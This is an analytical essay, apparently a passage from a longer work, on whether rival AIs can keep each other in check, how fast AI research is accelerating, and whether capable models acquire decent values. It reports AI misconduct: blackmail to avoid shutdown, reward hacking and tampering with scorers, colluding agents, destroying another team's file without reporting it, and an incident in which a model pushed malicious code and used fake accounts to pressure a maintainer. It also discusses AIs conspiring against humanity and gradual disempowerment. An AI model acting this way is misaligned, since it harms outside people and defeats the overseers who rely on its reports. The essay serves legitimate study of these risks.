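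Spreading ownership is also different from having many AIs. A million people could jointly own one AI with a badly chosen goal, and there would be no rival AI to restrain it. Brin's approach requires AIs that others can identify and watch, but anyone with enough hardware can run an open model in private, so the more freely Goertzel's side distributes AIs, the harder they become to identify.

### An immune system against attacks

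Mindplex reports that the January 2026 debate included another alternative to total control, a "technological immune system". Society would build defences in advance, such as vaccines against engineered diseases and "lawyer bots" against harmful AIs. The proposal was a reply to "Moore's Law of Mad Science", which holds that the IQ needed to destroy the world drops by one point every 18 months. If this were literally true, the required IQ would fall from 145 to 130 in about 22 years, and the number of people who met it would rise from roughly 11 million to 190 million.

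Suppose an attacker uses an AI to design a virus. The attacker needs DNA, and 50 firms sell it. If each firm has a 99 per cent chance of refusing the order, and the attacker tries them all, the chance that at least one fills it is about 40 per cent. Adding more sellers raises that chance, because the attacker needs only one careless firm.

After the attacker releases the virus, having many defenders makes detection more likely. Suppose 50 groups test patients and sewage for new diseases, and each has a 10 per cent chance of noticing this one in the first week. If they work independently, the chance that at least one notices it that week is over 99 per cent, and one warning can alert everyone.

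The defenders then have to act in time. If the virus starts in 100 people and infections double every four days, about 100,000 people will have caught it after 40 days and, if nothing slows the spread, more than 3 billion after 100 days. AIs might design a vaccine within hours, but people still have to test, manufacture and deliver it, and a thousand more AI designers would not shorten those steps. The best defences, such as filters for indoor air, work against almost any airborne virus and are in place beforehand.

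Defenders have better odds against a cyberattack, because a patch can spread as fast as the attack, although hospitals and power stations are often slow to install patches. *Gradual paths to collective flourishing* suggests that rivals could build far stronger defences without alarming each other if they could prove that the defences had no offensive use. It adds that some attacks may be so cheap that defence is practically impossible. People would then have to prevent the technology, agree on mutual restraint or hand authority to a central body. Someone who makes the AI exception can accept all this and reply that superhuman AI is the technology that most clearly calls for such measures.

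### When the watchers cooperate

Rival AIs protect people only if they do not join forces. Suppose twenty AIs are plotting against humanity, and each has a 10 per cent chance of reporting the plot. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one reports it is about 88 per cent. If they are copies of one model and all decide alike, it is only 10 per cent. Brin's argument about delusions has the same weakness. AIs trained on similar text with similar methods may make the same mistakes, in which case none of them will notice the mistakes in the others.

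Informers also need a large enough reward. If the twenty AIs had a 50% chance of seizing everything and would share it equally, each could expect a fortieth of the world's resources from joining in. A bounty of electricity and memory would have to be worth more than that, and the informer would have to trust that people would still be able to provide it.

Brin partly concedes the point. In *Contemplating Artificial Intelligence* (2026), he writes that AIs will easily understand the idea of splitting into independent units, but may find it hard to keep those units separate and sincerely competing. On the web page for his book *AIlien Minds* (2026), he warns that AIs "collude and manipulate for advantage" once they can act for themselves. He is criticizing people who hope to teach AIs ethics, but the warning counts at least as strongly against a plan in which AIs report each other.

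One reader of Brin's 2023 post asked a chatbot called Pi to criticise the plan, and got back the suggestion that AIs should work together, with shared databases and common standards, instead of policing each other. That would remove the rivalry the plan depends on.

Brin's last resort is to persuade the AIs. He argues that open competition has produced more wealth and discovery than any hierarchy, and that it produced AI itself, so intelligent machines ought to see its advantages. They might well agree and organise themselves that way, but that would not mean they had any reason to include humans.

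### Losing control without a plot

AIs could compete as Brin hopes and still leave people powerless. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that economies, cultures and governments serve people fairly well for two reasons. People steer them deliberately, for example by voting and choosing what to buy. These systems also depend on people's work, which limits how badly they can fail people. The importance of this dependence is easy to miss because every known society has had it.

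AI could gradually remove the need. A company whose managers insist on checking every decision will lose business to one that lets an AI decide, and governments face similar pressure from other governments. Suppose that firms run by people start with 90 per cent of the economy but grow ten percentage points a year more slowly than firms run by AIs. Their share falls below half after about 22 years and to 10 per cent after about 44, even if no AI attacks anyone or breaks a law.

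Governments that live on oil revenue need less tax from their citizens and tend to be less responsive to them. Kulveit and colleagues expect a government that lives on AI profits to behave much the same way. Such a government could also have AI police that never refuse an order. People might stay comfortable for a long time while losing their influence. In the worse case, AIs would outbid them for land and energy until people could not afford necessities.

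Kulveit and colleagues also question the hope that institutions will keep each other in check. The links through which one institution restrains another can also corrupt it, as when tobacco companies used their wealth to influence government policy and public attitudes. Fixing one problem may also create another. If the state supports everyone who has lost their job to AI, people come to depend on the state just when it no longer needs them.

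Reciprocal accountability requires an offender, and gradual loss of control may not have one. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies it as a risk with many agents and no single defining event. An AI rewarded with electricity for exposing rivals' faults has nothing to expose when every company obeys the law but employs fewer people. It might even speed up the process by pointing out how many mistakes the remaining human workers make.

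*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises such scenarios and points out that they all assume technology advances without interruption while people lose power. This is doubtful, because people who have lost their incomes can still vote, strike and riot. But they would have to do so while governments and companies still needed something from them.

### Is a single owner worse?

Brin and Goertzel can accept much of this and still answer that concentrated power is worse. Like More, Brin thinks only a dictatorship could stop everyone from building AI, and he adds that such a dictatorship would need AI to watch the entire planet. If a tyrant or the AI itself took over that system, they could use it to rule the world. Goertzel thinks a few incompetent or self-centred developers are far more dangerous than a large public working in the open.

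*Gradual Disempowerment* gives a good reason to share their fear. Even dictators have needed soldiers and officials, who can refuse orders or join a coup. A ruler with obedient AIs would need neither, and solving the technical problem of making AIs obey would only strengthen that ruler.

But there are options between one owner and unlimited copies. A dozen companies could run AIs in large data centres that inspectors visit, and each could pay to have its rivals' AIs look for faults in its own. This would divide power without giving every would-be attacker a copy. It resembles Brin's plan much more than Goertzel's, and it needs a referee strong enough to break up the largest AI but too weak to rule. Brin accepts that competition collapses unless something makes and enforces the rules. He hopes for "just barely enough overmind" to do this, but has not explained how to keep an overmind that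 small.

Companies can also collude, and it is not always clear whether they should. In *The Depth-Psychology of Dario’s Precalculatedly Abortive “AI Slowdown”* (2026), Goertzel attacks an essay of 12 September by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, that called on the leading laboratories to improve their models more slowly, an appeal Goertzel calls dubious. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk quickly added their names to it, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind did so more cautiously. Rivals who slow down together may be protecting the public or their lead over everyone outside the agreement, and an outsider would have trouble telling which.

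## Has any AI project pulled away from the rest?

Brin's plan works only while the strongest AIs stay nearly equal, and Hanson has long predicted that they will. When he and Yudkowsky debated this in 2008, they had to argue from an imaginary toolmaker and the history of apes, but now there are real projects to examine. The leading ones all use deep learning, in which engineers train a large neural network by adjusting the strengths of its connections until it does well on examples.

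Whether one AI project could leave the rest of the world behind depends on whether progress comes in a few large jumps or many small steps, how simple the recipe for AI is, whether discoveries stay with whoever makes them, and whether AI speeds up its own improvement. So far Yudkowsky has been closer to the truth about the recipe, and Hanson about the spread of discoveries. The evidence on self-improvement has changed a great deal in the past year.

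### One method in place of many modules

Hanson expected a broadly capable AI to need thousands of good modules, which many firms would build up over decades. AlphaGo Zero, a program from the Google laboratory DeepMind that plays the board game Go, was an early sign that this might be wrong. It started with the rules and no human games. A neural network suggested moves, a search looked ahead to find which worked out best, and the network then learned to suggest those moves, so each search began with better suggestions than the last.

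*AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate* (Yudkowsky, 2017) pointed out that AlphaGo Zero surpassed the best human players after three days of playing against itself. It was also simpler than earlier versions, which used two networks and started by studying expert games. On Yudkowsky's reading of Hanson, accumulated human know-how was supposed to prevent such rapid gains. AlphaGo Zero used none of the centuries of human knowledge about Go and played better without it. Within about two years, Go programs went from being no match for professionals to being far better than any of them, without needing to redesign themselves.

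Hanson replied that one narrow program is poor evidence about how complex a broadly capable one must be, and that the most broadly capable systems available would be better evidence. That was a fair reply in 2017, but broadly capable systems have since arrived, and most of them share one design.

*Attention Is All You Need* (2017), by Vaswani and colleagues at Google, described that design, the transformer. For each word in a passage, a transformer calculates how relevant the other words are and mixes in more information from the more relevant ones. It can do this for all the words in a training passage at once, which suits modern chips. The team built it for translation, but it also works on computer code, images and sound. A large language model is usually a transformer trained to predict the next piece of an enormous amount of text, and then trained further on good answers and on problems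 whose solutions a computer can check.

Researchers used to build separate programs to translate, answer questions and summarise documents. A single language model can now do all of these, and can also write software and prove theorems. This is strong evidence against the idea that each ability needs its own specialised module.

Hanson defended a version of that idea in *How Lumpy AI Services?* (2019). The engineer Eric Drexler had proposed that advanced AI would consist of many narrow services, often from separate firms, none with a task broad enough to make taking over the world useful. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, objected that in vision and language, a single deep learning system trained from end to end had beaten systems that engineers had divided into parts. He therefore expected one unified agent to outperform a collection of services at most tasks.

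Hanson thought this resembled the old Marxist prediction that each industry would end up with a single monopolist. Economists have since found that firms tend to make what they must coordinate closely with their main business and buy the rest, so most scholars do not expect unregulated firms to become huge. Hanson thought software would follow the same pattern. He called it "a vast exaggeration" to conclude from today's machine learning that much more capable systems would have little internal structure.

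Shah was right about the models themselves. Hanson has a better case when it comes to the systems around them, since models now use search engines and proof checkers and divide large jobs among teams of agents. But the agents in a team are often copies of one model, whereas Hanson and Drexler had pictured different products from different suppliers.

Language models also learn from human knowledge, whereas AlphaGo Zero discarded it, which was the point Yudkowsky stressed most. Their training data is text that many millions of people wrote, so it includes the accumulated culture that Hanson thought indispensable. This makes it easier for rivals to keep up, because much of the text is open to anyone who can afford to collect and train on it.

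### Smooth curves and sudden jumps

Hanson did not think AlphaGo Zero showed that AI was unusually lumpy, meaning that most of its progress came from a few big discoveries. He compared it to a single large earthquake, which should hardly change anyone's estimate of how often large earthquakes happen, though two in a row would be stronger evidence. Yudkowsky complained in a podcast that he could not tell what would change Hanson's mind short of the world ending. Hanson answered by proposing a test based on citations, which follow nearly the same pattern in most fields of science, with a few papers collecting a great many and most collecting few. If machine learning advanced in bigger jumps than other fields, its citations should be more concentrated, and he expected that they would not be.

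The test is clever, but it would miss the lumps that matter most here, discoveries that a company keeps secret, because they collect no citations. Hanson also granted that citations might follow an advance's rank within its field rather than its size, in which case all fields would look equally lumpy even if they weren't.

Better evidence came from what happened when researchers made language models bigger. Kaplan and colleagues, in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), measured a model's loss, L, which is roughly how badly it predicts the next piece of text. They found that it falls with the computing power used in training, C, along a smooth curve:

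L ∝ C^(−0.05).

Ten times as much computing lowers the loss by about 11 per cent, and a million times as much halves it. Details such as the network's depth or width made little difference within a broad range.

Yudkowsky expected a simple, general method to achieve a lot, and one has. But it improves a little with each tenfold increase in spending, so it favours whoever can buy the most chips and does not give a sudden victory to a small team with a clever idea. Rivals can also estimate what the next step will cost.

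Smooth progress in prediction can produce sudden changes in what a model can do. Suppose a task takes 50 steps and one mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right 95 per cent of the time completes the task in about 8 per cent of attempts. With 99 per cent accuracy per step, it succeeds in about 61 per cent. One of Hanson's readers similarly argued that many small improvements to the atomic bomb each added nothing to the explosion until together they took it from zero to 22 kilotons.

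The pace of progress has also jumped at least once. Epoch AI, a research group that combines many tests into a single index of capability, found that the best score grew almost twice as fast after April 2024 as in the two years before. The change roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models, which learn by trial and error to work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI cautions that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are hard to check.

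If one idea nearly doubled the field's pace, it was a large lump, but it did not stay with one company. OpenAI released a reasoning model in September 2024 without explaining its training method. The following January, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model of similar strength that anyone could download, along with an account of its method. The transformer spread even more easily because Google published it, and OpenAI built its GPT models on it.

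Hanson returned to the subject in *Foom Update* (2022), after people had urged him to change his mind. He agreed that the new systems were impressive across a wide range of tasks, used fairly simple designs, and suggested "a substantial influence of architecture on system performance," but he did not think this influence was clearly greater than it had been for earlier AI. He also noted that the best systems were not much better than the second and third best, and that they had done almost nothing to improve themselves. He did not see this kind of progress as a local explosion.

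Yudkowsky thought events had gone further in his direction than he had argued in 2008, because AI had needed so little complexity to gain such general abilities. But he admitted that he had not foreseen how far AI would get without improving itself. He now found it more plausible that AIs might spend a while at roughly human level before any intelligence explosion began. That would give people time to study them, as Goertzel hopes to, and competitors time to catch up.

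### How far ahead is the leader?

On 30 September 2026, three models were almost level on the Intelligence Index, a combined score from the independent tester Artificial Analysis. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) gives a score of 53 for both Google's new model of that name and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, and 52 for OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol. Google's previous large model, released a little over seven months earlier, had scored 30. The research firm SemiAnalysis had written that Google's odds of reaching the top again had "dropped to zero."

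Six weeks later Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2. Artificial Analysis, on its page *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* (2026), gave it 65, the highest score of any model and 12 points more than Google and OpenAI had in September. Google had gained 23 points in a little over seven months, so at that rate 12 points is about four months of progress. This estimate is rough, since a point near the top of the index may be harder to gain than one lower down. OpenAI has since released GPT-6.2 Astra.

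The best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are Chinese and trail the leading models by some months. They therefore let people do, for little money, roughly what only the leading models could do a few months earlier.

Two mathematical proofs from November 2026 show how close the top two projects are. Scott Aaronson reports in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026) that Anthropic released an AI-written proof that VP ≠ VNP on 23 November, and OpenAI released one later the same day. The problem had been open since the late 1970s. It concerns the permanent, a number calculated from a square grid of numbers much like the better-known determinant, but without the minus signs. The proofs establish that calculating the permanent of a large grid, unlike calculating its determinant, takes an unmanageable number of additions and multiplications.

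Both companies also supplied versions of their proofs that a computer can check. OpenAI may already have had its proof when Anthropic's came out, in which case two projects independently solved a famous problem at about the same time. If OpenAI found its proof only after seeing Anthropic's, a rival reproduced a major discovery in less than a day. Either explanation would fit Hanson's view that no single project is likely to pull far ahead of the others.

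None of these gaps is close to the lead that Yudkowsky described in 2008. A project four months ahead of its nearest rival is far from being stronger than the rest of the world combined.

Revenue is the one measure on which a company seems to be pulling away. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, estimates that OpenAI's revenue has been multiplying by three to four each year and Anthropic's by about ten. At those rates, Anthropic's revenue relative to OpenAI's roughly triples every year, and a company can use revenue to buy more chips. Such growth cannot last long, because the money available to spend on AI is limited. Anthropic also earns its revenue by selling the use of its models, as Hanson expected an inventor to do, rather than keeping them to itself like UberTool.

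### How much of the research does AI do?

When Hanson wrote *Foom Update*, he could say that AI did almost nothing to improve itself, but that is no longer true. Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (2026) reports the company's estimate that its model Claude led 26 per cent of its AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1 per cent in February.

The Chinese technology site IT之家 explains how Anthropic measured Claude's share of its internal AI research and development in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Anthropic collected about 15,000 tasks from July's work records and messages and grouped them by type. Claude investigated how people carried out each type, and a separate Claude model rated each type on a scale from no AI to full autonomy. Claude counted as leading a task when it could do most of the work from a general instruction while people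 only supervised. It led 26 per cent of the work and at least collaborated on more than 90 per cent, but did none of it entirely on its own.

A company that asks its own model to rate the model's contribution may get an inflated figure. Even if the figure is exact, it does not show how much faster research has become. If the work that Claude leads took no time and everything else stayed the same, research as a whole would go only 1/(1 − 0.26), or about 1.35, times as fast.

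METR, an outside group that evaluates AI models, tried to measure the speed directly. Its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, studying internal data and interviewing researchers. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's finding that Anthropic's models have improved on a capability index at about 1.9 times the earlier rate since October 2025, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

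METR guesses that AI is responsible for about 80 per cent of the acceleration, and is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause it. On those figures, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times what it was. But researchers told METR that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions by itself to the most important parts of training a model.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much AI must be helping each researcher for overall progress to double. Part of that progress comes from bigger training runs, which have not sped up, so better methods must make up the difference. If better methods had been supplying half the progress, they must now arrive three times as fast, though Cotra allows for a range of two to three. Finding them takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If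 the two matter equally and computing power stays fixed, finding methods three times as fast takes nine times the labour, and finding them twice as fast takes four times. The easiest discoveries also run out sooner. Cotra therefore estimates, with great uncertainty, that AI must be multiplying each researcher's labour by about ten, close to the twelvefold speed-up that Anthropic's staff report.

If Cotra is right, making researchers ten times as fast has only doubled the pace of progress, which fits Hanson's view that improving one part of a complex system has a limited effect on the whole. But Cotra argues that faster progress produces better AIs, which speed up researchers further, and that a simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. The extrapolation assumes that each generation of AI adds enough labour to make up for the growing difficulty of new discoveries. This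 is the old question of whether Yudkowsky's k is above or below 1, and one year of data from one company cannot settle it.

By contrast, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published in October, finds no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research, though AI has automated some parts. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) reports that about 88 per cent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, and that Google attributed Argon's unusually high score to more computing power and organisational investment.

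Yet The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reports that in an interview that appeared on 29 November, DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities. The article uses the phrase for AI that helps scientists design, train and debug its successors. Such help can be valuable without speeding up the whole process very much. The situation may also have changed in a few weeks, and a company has commercial reasons to sound as if it is keeping up.

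People who study the subject professionally also disagree. *When AI Builds AI*, by Toner, Beers and colleagues, reports on a workshop about automated AI research. It describes how some observers see the laboratories' current use of AI as a step towards full automation and rapid acceleration, while others see it as a mundane extension of existing software tools.

### Signs of a runaway lead

Anthropic's and Google's figures can be checked against each other. If the two companies used to advance at the same speed, and Anthropic now moves 1.9 times as fast while Google has not sped up, Anthropic would pull ahead of Google each year by almost 11 months of progress at the old speed, and outsiders should soon notice. METR's own comparison suggests a smaller difference, since the acceleration was 1.4 times instead of 1.9 when it included models from all developers. This might mean that Anthropic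 is drawing ahead, but METR also thinks the company's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its recent gains.

The public sees only part of the race, because the leading companies have stronger models they have not released. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, observes that someone who looks only at Anthropic's public models could still argue that, apart from one jump, the rate of progress has not changed. The acceleration becomes clear only when its internal models are included. A company could thus be well ahead of its rivals for months while public rankings showed a close contest, or look far ahead because a rival had not yet released a better model.

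Even METR could not publish most of the evidence it found most informative. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), it writes that Anthropic removed this evidence to protect information that "could accelerate other AI developers." Anthropic evidently believes its rivals would quickly benefit from learning what it knows. Its secrecy is a little like UberTool's, but the reason for it is Hanson's point that discoveries are easy to copy. Anthropic says in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it plans to give outside evaluators continuing access to its systems and data. If its competitors did the same, someone might be able to compare the companies' unreleased models.

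A lead that widens month after month would be the strongest evidence in Yudkowsky's favour. One could measure how long the runner-up takes to match each of the leader's best models, including unreleased ones. If the delay grew from four months to six and then to ten, that would seriously weaken Hanson's argument. A constant delay could also hide a growing gap in capability, because if progress becomes twice as fast, a company four months behind has to make up what used to be eight months of progress.

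The reason for a widening lead would matter. A company that bought more chips than anyone else might become dangerously powerful, but its success would not show that an AI had found a secret way to improve itself. The evidence would be stronger if a rival with just as much computing power kept falling further behind. It would be more worrying still if the leader stopped selling its best models just as its research sped up, since it would be giving up revenue for something it valued more.

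Hanson's side would have a stronger case if AI took over most research at several companies and those companies still stayed within a few months of each other. This may be testable soon. Mowshowitz quotes an extrapolation by Benjamin Todd in which Claude leads Anthropic's research by the middle of 2027 and has plausibly automated nearly all of it by the end of that year.

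## Do capable AIs acquire decent values?

If AIs take over most of the research at several companies, much will depend on how they behave when nobody is checking. Goertzel is hopeful because he thinks intelligence and compassion tend to grow together. In his 2025 reply to Yudkowsky and Soares, he writes that language models already show this "to a limited extent".

In 2012 he disputed the strict form of the orthogonality thesis. He now grants "in theory" that a brilliant mind could have a stupid goal, but says that in practice certain kinds of minds develop certain kinds of values. One brilliant machine that cared only about paperclips would prove the orthogonality thesis, but his claim would still hold if most capable machines turned out to be kind. His claim also covers only the minds people are likely to build, which start from human values and data, not minds picked at random.

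Goertzel conflates the idea that intelligence itself brings compassion with the idea that people can teach a mind good values. He cites the fact that training changes how language models behave as evidence that intelligence and values are intertwined. This supports the second idea but counts somewhat against the first, because if engineers can make a model kinder or crueller while leaving it about as intelligent as before, its intelligence does not determine its values.

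### Mammals and reptiles

As evidence from nature, Goertzel says that mammals are more intelligent than reptiles and earthworms and also show more warmth. He adds that humans feel compassion for a wider range of creatures than most other mammals do, because their intelligence lets them empathise with beings unlike themselves.

Warmth and intelligence do occur together in mammals, but probably because both go with a long childhood. Young mammals die unless their mother feeds them, so natural selection favoured mothers who cared, and long care gives a large brain time to grow and learn. An AI has no childhood of that kind. Outside mammals, the two traits can occur separately. Crocodiles aren't known for their intelligence, but they guard their nests and carry their hatchlings to the water. Octopuses are good at solving puzzles, but they get no care after hatching, live mostly alone and sometimes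 eat each other.

Chimpanzees and bonobos make a better comparison, because they are each other's closest relatives and about equally intelligent. Male chimpanzees band together to kill their neighbours, while nobody has confirmed such a raid among bonobos. Higher intelligence doesn't explain why bonobos are gentler.

Goertzel's case is stronger for humans. It takes intelligence to work out that a whale can suffer, or to worry about strangers on another continent. But understanding makes such compassion possible and does not guarantee it. People know that pigs feel pain and eat them anyway, and organising a genocide also takes a very intelligent species.

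### What a model can learn from good advice

Language models are better evidence than animals because they are minds that people have built from human data. They understand ordinary moral language. A model can explain why a remark was cruel or a promise unfair, though nobody defined cruelty or fairness for it. The case for treating AI as an exception rests partly on the claim that human values are very hard to write down or to instil in a machine. Engineers no longer need to write them down, so the first part of that claim is now much weaker.

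The other half is about conduct, which training can also change. In 2025 Anthropic reported that models from several companies sometimes behaved very badly in fictional dilemmas, for example by blackmailing an engineer who was about to shut them down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) looked for a way to prevent this. They worked mostly with two older models, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5, whose pretraining ended before Anthropic published the dilemmas, so the models could not have recognised them.

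Sonnet 4 misbehaved in an average of 22 per cent of runs across tests that tempted it to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime. The researchers first trained the model on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting very similar temptations, but the rate fell only to 15 per cent. When the AI in the examples also explained its ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3 per cent. Training on nearly three times as much of this material reduced it to about 1 per cent.

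The most efficient training looked much less like the test. In it, a person describes a dilemma they face, such as a chance to reach a reasonable goal by getting round a rule, and the AI gives thoughtful advice without acting itself. Three million tokens (short pieces of text) of this advice worked as well as 85 million tokens of practice. The advice had to be good, though. Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why. Without this rewriting, the model still misbehaved in 19 per cent of runs.

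Kutasov and colleagues also had models read documents about the constitution and made-up stories in which AIs behave admirably. This cut the rate of blackmail in one test from 65 to 19 per cent, although the stories were not about blackmail. Improvements from the constitution documents lasted through later training by trial and error.

These results are good evidence for Goertzel's hope that people can raise an AI well. Advising someone on a copyright dispute has little in common with deciding whether to blackmail an engineer, so the model apparently learned something broader than a list of forbidden acts.

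They are not evidence that intelligence caused the change, since Sonnet 4 was much the same model before and after. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence. Two models given identical final training in good behaviour could still end up with different values, depending on which documents they had been trained on beforehand. Such models can be equally intelligent but differ in character, as chimpanzees and bonobos do.

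Training can also make a model's values worse. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2025) trained a capable OpenAI model on about 6,000 examples in which an AI gives its user unsafe computer code without saying so. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, and sometimes said that AIs should enslave humans. The effect disappeared when the user in the examples had asked for unsafe code for a good reason, such as teaching a class. The model seems to have learned what sort of character would behave that way and then acted like that character in every context. Goertzel is right that values tend to come in bundles, but a capable model can also acquire a bad bundle.

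Models learn both good and bad values from human writing. Kutasov and colleagues think that when safety training does not cover a situation, a model falls back on the text it was first trained on, which includes a lot of science fiction about treacherous machines. Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. Researchers also got different answers when they asked models what Claude believes and what the models themselves believe, even with the later Claude Opus 4.5. Some of a model's good values may therefore belong to a character it usually plays.

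It is uncertain how far the good behaviour extends. The link blogger skybrian, in *Teaching Claude why*, quotes Anthropic's statement that no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has blackmailed anyone in this test, whereas Opus 4 did so up to 96 per cent of the time. But Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 had been trained on similar dilemmas, and Kutasov and colleagues found that such training did not improve a model's results on broader audits. Sonnet 4.5 almost never blackmailed anyone, yet it misbehaved far more often than Opus 4.5 in situations unlike its training. The researchers also acknowledge that they cannot rule out situations in which Claude would do harm that their tests do not detect. They do not believe their methods would make a model less likely to learn to cheat when its training environments encourage cheating.

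### Do cleverer models cheat less?

If intelligence brings decency, the most capable models should behave best. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests that the security start-up launched in early December 2026, provides a partial check. One test measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. Cheating includes tampering with the program that scores the work and crossing a boundary the agent should have respected. In *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, Faisal (2026) describes an agent that had to free space in shared storage. It deleted a large file that another team was still using, then finished without filing a report.

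The table gives some of the results that Gray Swan and Faisal report.

| Model | Developer | Runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

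The order near the top means little because the margins of error are wide. The range for Opus 5.5 is 1.2 to 7.8 per cent. But chance cannot explain the difference between Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7.

The table gives Goertzel's view some support, since Opus 5.5 cheats less than Opus 5, and Google's Gemini 4 models cheat far less than Gemini 3.8 Flash. But companies improve both their models' abilities and their safety training between releases, so these comparisons cannot show which of the two reduced the cheating. The news site CyberScoop reports that a study by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, found no link between cheating and capability, and that the researchers attributed the differences to how companies train their models.

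Sometimes a more capable model behaves worse. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) describes tests that AISI ran in September, before OpenAI released the model. With its cyber safeguards off, GPT-6 Astra carried out forbidden attacks on simulated outsiders more often than the older GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 did. Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, has the lowest rate of cheating in Gray Swan's table, but the two tests measure different things, so this doesn't show whether OpenAI fixed the earlier problem. The September results are still hard to reconcile with the idea that models become more restrained as they become more intelligent.

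Even the lowest cheating rate, 0.8 per cent, matters for an agent that works all day. If its ordinary work contained as many temptations as Gray Swan's scenarios, the agent would have about a 55 per cent chance of cheating at least once in 100 tasks.

An agent's behaviour also depends on what it sees other agents do. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six leading models. Agents that rarely cheated alone usually did so after seeing a teammate cheat. When they saw that the teammate's cheat had succeeded, 94 per cent followed. Even when an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34 per cent still cheated. Among agents that had earlier seen a successful cheat, 70 per cent cheated again on a new problem with no teammates' answers to copy, compared with 32 per cent of those that had seen an empty record.

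People also copy misconduct that is rewarded, so this behavior does not make the agents inhuman. But Goertzel wants AIs to develop in open contact with a large public, where they will see many bad examples. Values that fail after one bad example offer little protection there. The result is also a problem for Brin, who wants AIs to report each other's misconduct. Faisal writes that in July about 1,200 OpenAI agents, which were supposed to work in isolation, exchanged more than 70,000 messages as they looked for ways to fool a test's automatic scorer.

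### Knowing that an act is wrong

A mind can know what people value without acting on it. The best-known example is an accident at AISI the same month. The institute had given several models a cybersecurity puzzle that required retrieving a protected piece of data from a simulated network. To see what the models could do, it left them connected to the internet and switched off some of their safety filters.

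AISI's *Incident Report* says that an agent took unauthorised action against real people or organisations in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) counts nine such runs among the 43 by its model Claude Mythos 5, or about one in five. That apparently leaves one case among the other models' 79 runs. In the worst run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer into accepting the code. According to AISI (2026), nobody was harmed.

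Mythos 5 had something of an excuse, because in its written reasoning it often concluded that the people it was targeting were part of the simulation. Attacking a character in a game wrongs no real person, so a model that sincerely believes it is in a game may have decent values and a mistaken view of the facts.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) examined this excuse in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* by recreating the situation in simulation. They found that the model's arguments for thinking everyone was simulated were not valid. Mythos 5 also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Results for models from other companies were similar but weaker.

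So Mythos 5 could give the right moral answer and then not act on it. This is a bigger problem for Goertzel than if the model had never learned the answer, because more education would not obviously help. Anthropic had presumably trained Mythos 5 with the methods in *Teaching Claude Why*, since Kutasov and colleagues write that it has used them on every Claude model from Opus 4.5 onwards. Newer Claude models attack less often, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether this is because the training has improved or because the models more often realise they are being tested.

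These models' moral knowledge is patchy. In AISI's study of cheating, according to CyberScoop, fewer than half called their rule-breaking wrong when a user challenged them. But agents often act as if they expect people to object. *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which an agent deliberately acted against its user's intentions, and in 25 of them the agent both exceeded its authority and tried to conceal something. The list does not show how common such conduct is, because nobody knows how many jobs agents completed without incident.

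### Can good behaviour count against doom?

Yudkowsky replies that the hard part was always making an AI care about human values, not getting it to understand them. He expects a superintelligence to know what people want, perhaps better than they do. He and Soares are also unconvinced by friendly behaviour. They call language models "noisy sources of evidence" because companies train them repeatedly until they sound friendly, and many different goals could lead a model to act that way.

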